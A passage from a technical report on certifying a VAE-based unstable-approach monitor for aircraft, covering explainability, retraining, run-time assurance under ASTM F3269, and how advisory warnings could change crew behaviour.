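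The crew also needs to know what is wrong. Honeywell's rule-based system displays FLAPS, TOO FAST or TOO HIGH, which tells the pilots what to check. A VAE's total score could support only a vague message such as UNUSUAL APPROACH. The monitor could name the channel with the largest error, but that channel isn't always the source of the problem. The manufacturer should measure how often the displayed cause is correct for each type of anomaly. If it is often wrong, a vague message might be safer. An imperfect explanation does less harm in analysis after landing, because the analyst has time to compare all the channels.

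Evidence about how the network works could support the test results. Valentin and colleagues argue that tests on held-out data can't show whether a network has learned a sound method or a coincidence in the data. They split a runway-finding network's internal signals into 512 patterns and sorted these into "content", such as runway edges, and "style", such as haze. The output depended almost entirely on content. They also built a run-time check that used 34 of the patterns to judge whether the network had found enough runway features. The check had an AUC of 0.96 on an artificial data set.

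Engineers could check whether a flight VAE's latent variables follow speed, path and flap setting, or incidental differences such as each aircraft's sensor offsets. Nobody has yet shown that this check would predict which anomalies the VAE misses.

### Repeatable results and controlled changes

The same recording should always give the same result, so the monitor should decode the latent mean rather than a random draw. But as Pai notes, a fixed network that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time. If the VAE can't reconstruct the normal approach to one mountain airport, crews who fly there every day will keep getting false warnings. An average false alarm rate can hide this, so the manufacturer should also report the rate for each runway.

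The approval should apply to one exact version of the monitor, including its weights, scaling constants, threshold and software. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) calls for training that is fully documented and acceptably repeatable. But even with the same data and settings, NASA's networks differed noticeably between training runs, so a manufacturer can't test one network and install another trained the same way.

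EASA includes configuration control and performance monitoring in the evidence it expects. For this monitor, a reasonable process for retraining would be:

1. Analysts find out why performance has changed, and rule out a faulty sensor or a real safety problem before adding the new flights to the training data.
2. Engineers train the new version and set its threshold without using the test flights.
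3. They run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every flight on which the results differ, because an unchanged average can hide newly missed anomalies.
4. They repeat the tests for false warnings and missed anomalies on new flights, then run the new version in shadow mode before crews see its warnings.

Changing only the threshold takes less work than retraining, because the reconstructions stay the same and engineers can reuse the stored scores. But they still have to repeat the tests for false warnings and missed anomalies. Retraining every month would be impractical if each version needed a 300-day test.

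### Could simple checks make the VAE safe?

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes run-time assurance, a way to use a component that is too complex to verify by the usual methods. Simple, verified components supervise the complex one during flight. ASTM developed the standard for unmanned aircraft but notes that it may also apply to crewed ones.

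An input manager first checks the sensor data. A safety monitor then watches the complex component or the aircraft's behaviour. If either becomes unsafe, a switch gives control to a recovery function. For example, if a learned autopilot flew too close to the ground, the switch could give control to a simple program that makes the aircraft climb. A person can also act as the recovery function.

The standard requires the input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function to be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they meet the required level of rigour. A VAE therefore can't be the trusted safety monitor unless its manufacturer can already provide that evidence for a learned component, which is the difficulty run-time assurance is meant to avoid. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) similarly explains that the supervising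 parts need more assurance than the component they supervise, yet many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned.

A VAE could still add a check on another network, but the two might fail at the same time. *GURU* (2026) notes that learned models' uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most. A VAE's reconstruction error could have the same weakness, because its behaviour on unfamiliar data is hard to predict.

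It makes more sense to treat the VAE as the component that needs supervision. The existing approach warnings would run separately, and the VAE could not suppress or delay them. A verified input check would turn the VAE off if a sensor failed or conditions left the operational design domain (ODD). The known types of unstable approach would then have the same protection as before, however badly the VAE performed.

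Simple checks are less able to limit the VAE's false warnings. Suppose the VAE can warn the crew only if a simple rule also finds that speed, descent rate or another value is close to its limit. If the rule triggers on 2% of normal approaches, it guarantees that at most 2% of them get a false warning, but the Gaussian VAE's own rate is already lower, at 1.4%. The combined rate would be 0.028% if the two triggered independently, but a gusty approach is likely to trigger both.

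A stricter rule would give a better guarantee but would also block more of the VAE's useful warnings. It would block every warning about an approach in which each value is ordinary and only the combination is wrong, which is the main type of anomaly that the VAE could help detect.

ASTM lists easier upgrades as another benefit of run-time assurance, because the verified parts keep the aircraft safe even when the complex component changes. This benefit is limited for the approach monitor because the VAE's false alarm rate would have to be tested again after each retraining, although the existing warnings would not.

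### Can an advisory monitor only help?

The VAE doesn't make the aircraft's equipment less safe, because it only gives advice and leaves the existing warnings in place. The manufacturer could argue from this that the aircraft is no less safe overall, but the VAE may also change how the crew behaves. Pilots may pay less attention if they expect the monitor to catch problems, or stop trusting warnings if too many are false.

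Suppose 100 of an airline's 100,000 approaches are dangerous, and crews and existing warnings resolve 95 of them. If the VAE flags 78% of the other five and crews respond to half of its warnings, about three remain unresolved instead of five. But if crews become less attentive because they have the VAE, and only 90 are resolved without its warnings, about six remain. In this example, the VAE makes flying less safe if the number resolved without its warnings falls from 95 to below 92.

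The VAE may also be less effective on the approaches that everyone else misses. If it flags only 30% of them, the benefit disappears when the number falls from 95 to 94. A simulator trial would need thousands of approaches to detect such a small change in crews' attention.

Assuming that crews would respond half the time may be optimistic. Honeywell's *There is a better approach with SmartRunway® and SmartLanding®* quotes a Flight Safety Foundation study, which found that pilots "with overwhelming frequency elect to continue an unstable approach rather than go around". Honeywell uses this finding to sell its own warning system, but the finding also suggests that a warning alone may not change what the crew does.

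False warnings can cause harm even if most crews ignore them. At a false-warning rate of 1.4%, the VAE would raise about 1,400 false warnings over the 100,000 approaches. If crews abandoned the landing after one in ten, the airline would make about 140 unnecessary go-arounds to resolve about two dangerous approaches. Crews who learned to ignore the VAE might also respond more slowly to the existing warnings, especially if the two sounded alike.

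Shadow mode can't measure these effects, because the crew never sees the warnings. The manufacturer would need simulator trials that compare crews with and without the VAE and last long enough for pilots to get used to it. The trials should include false warnings at the expected rate and dangerous approaches that the VAE fails to flag. If crews with the VAE handled those dangerous approaches worse than crews without it, the manufacturer could no longer argue that an advisory monitor can only help.
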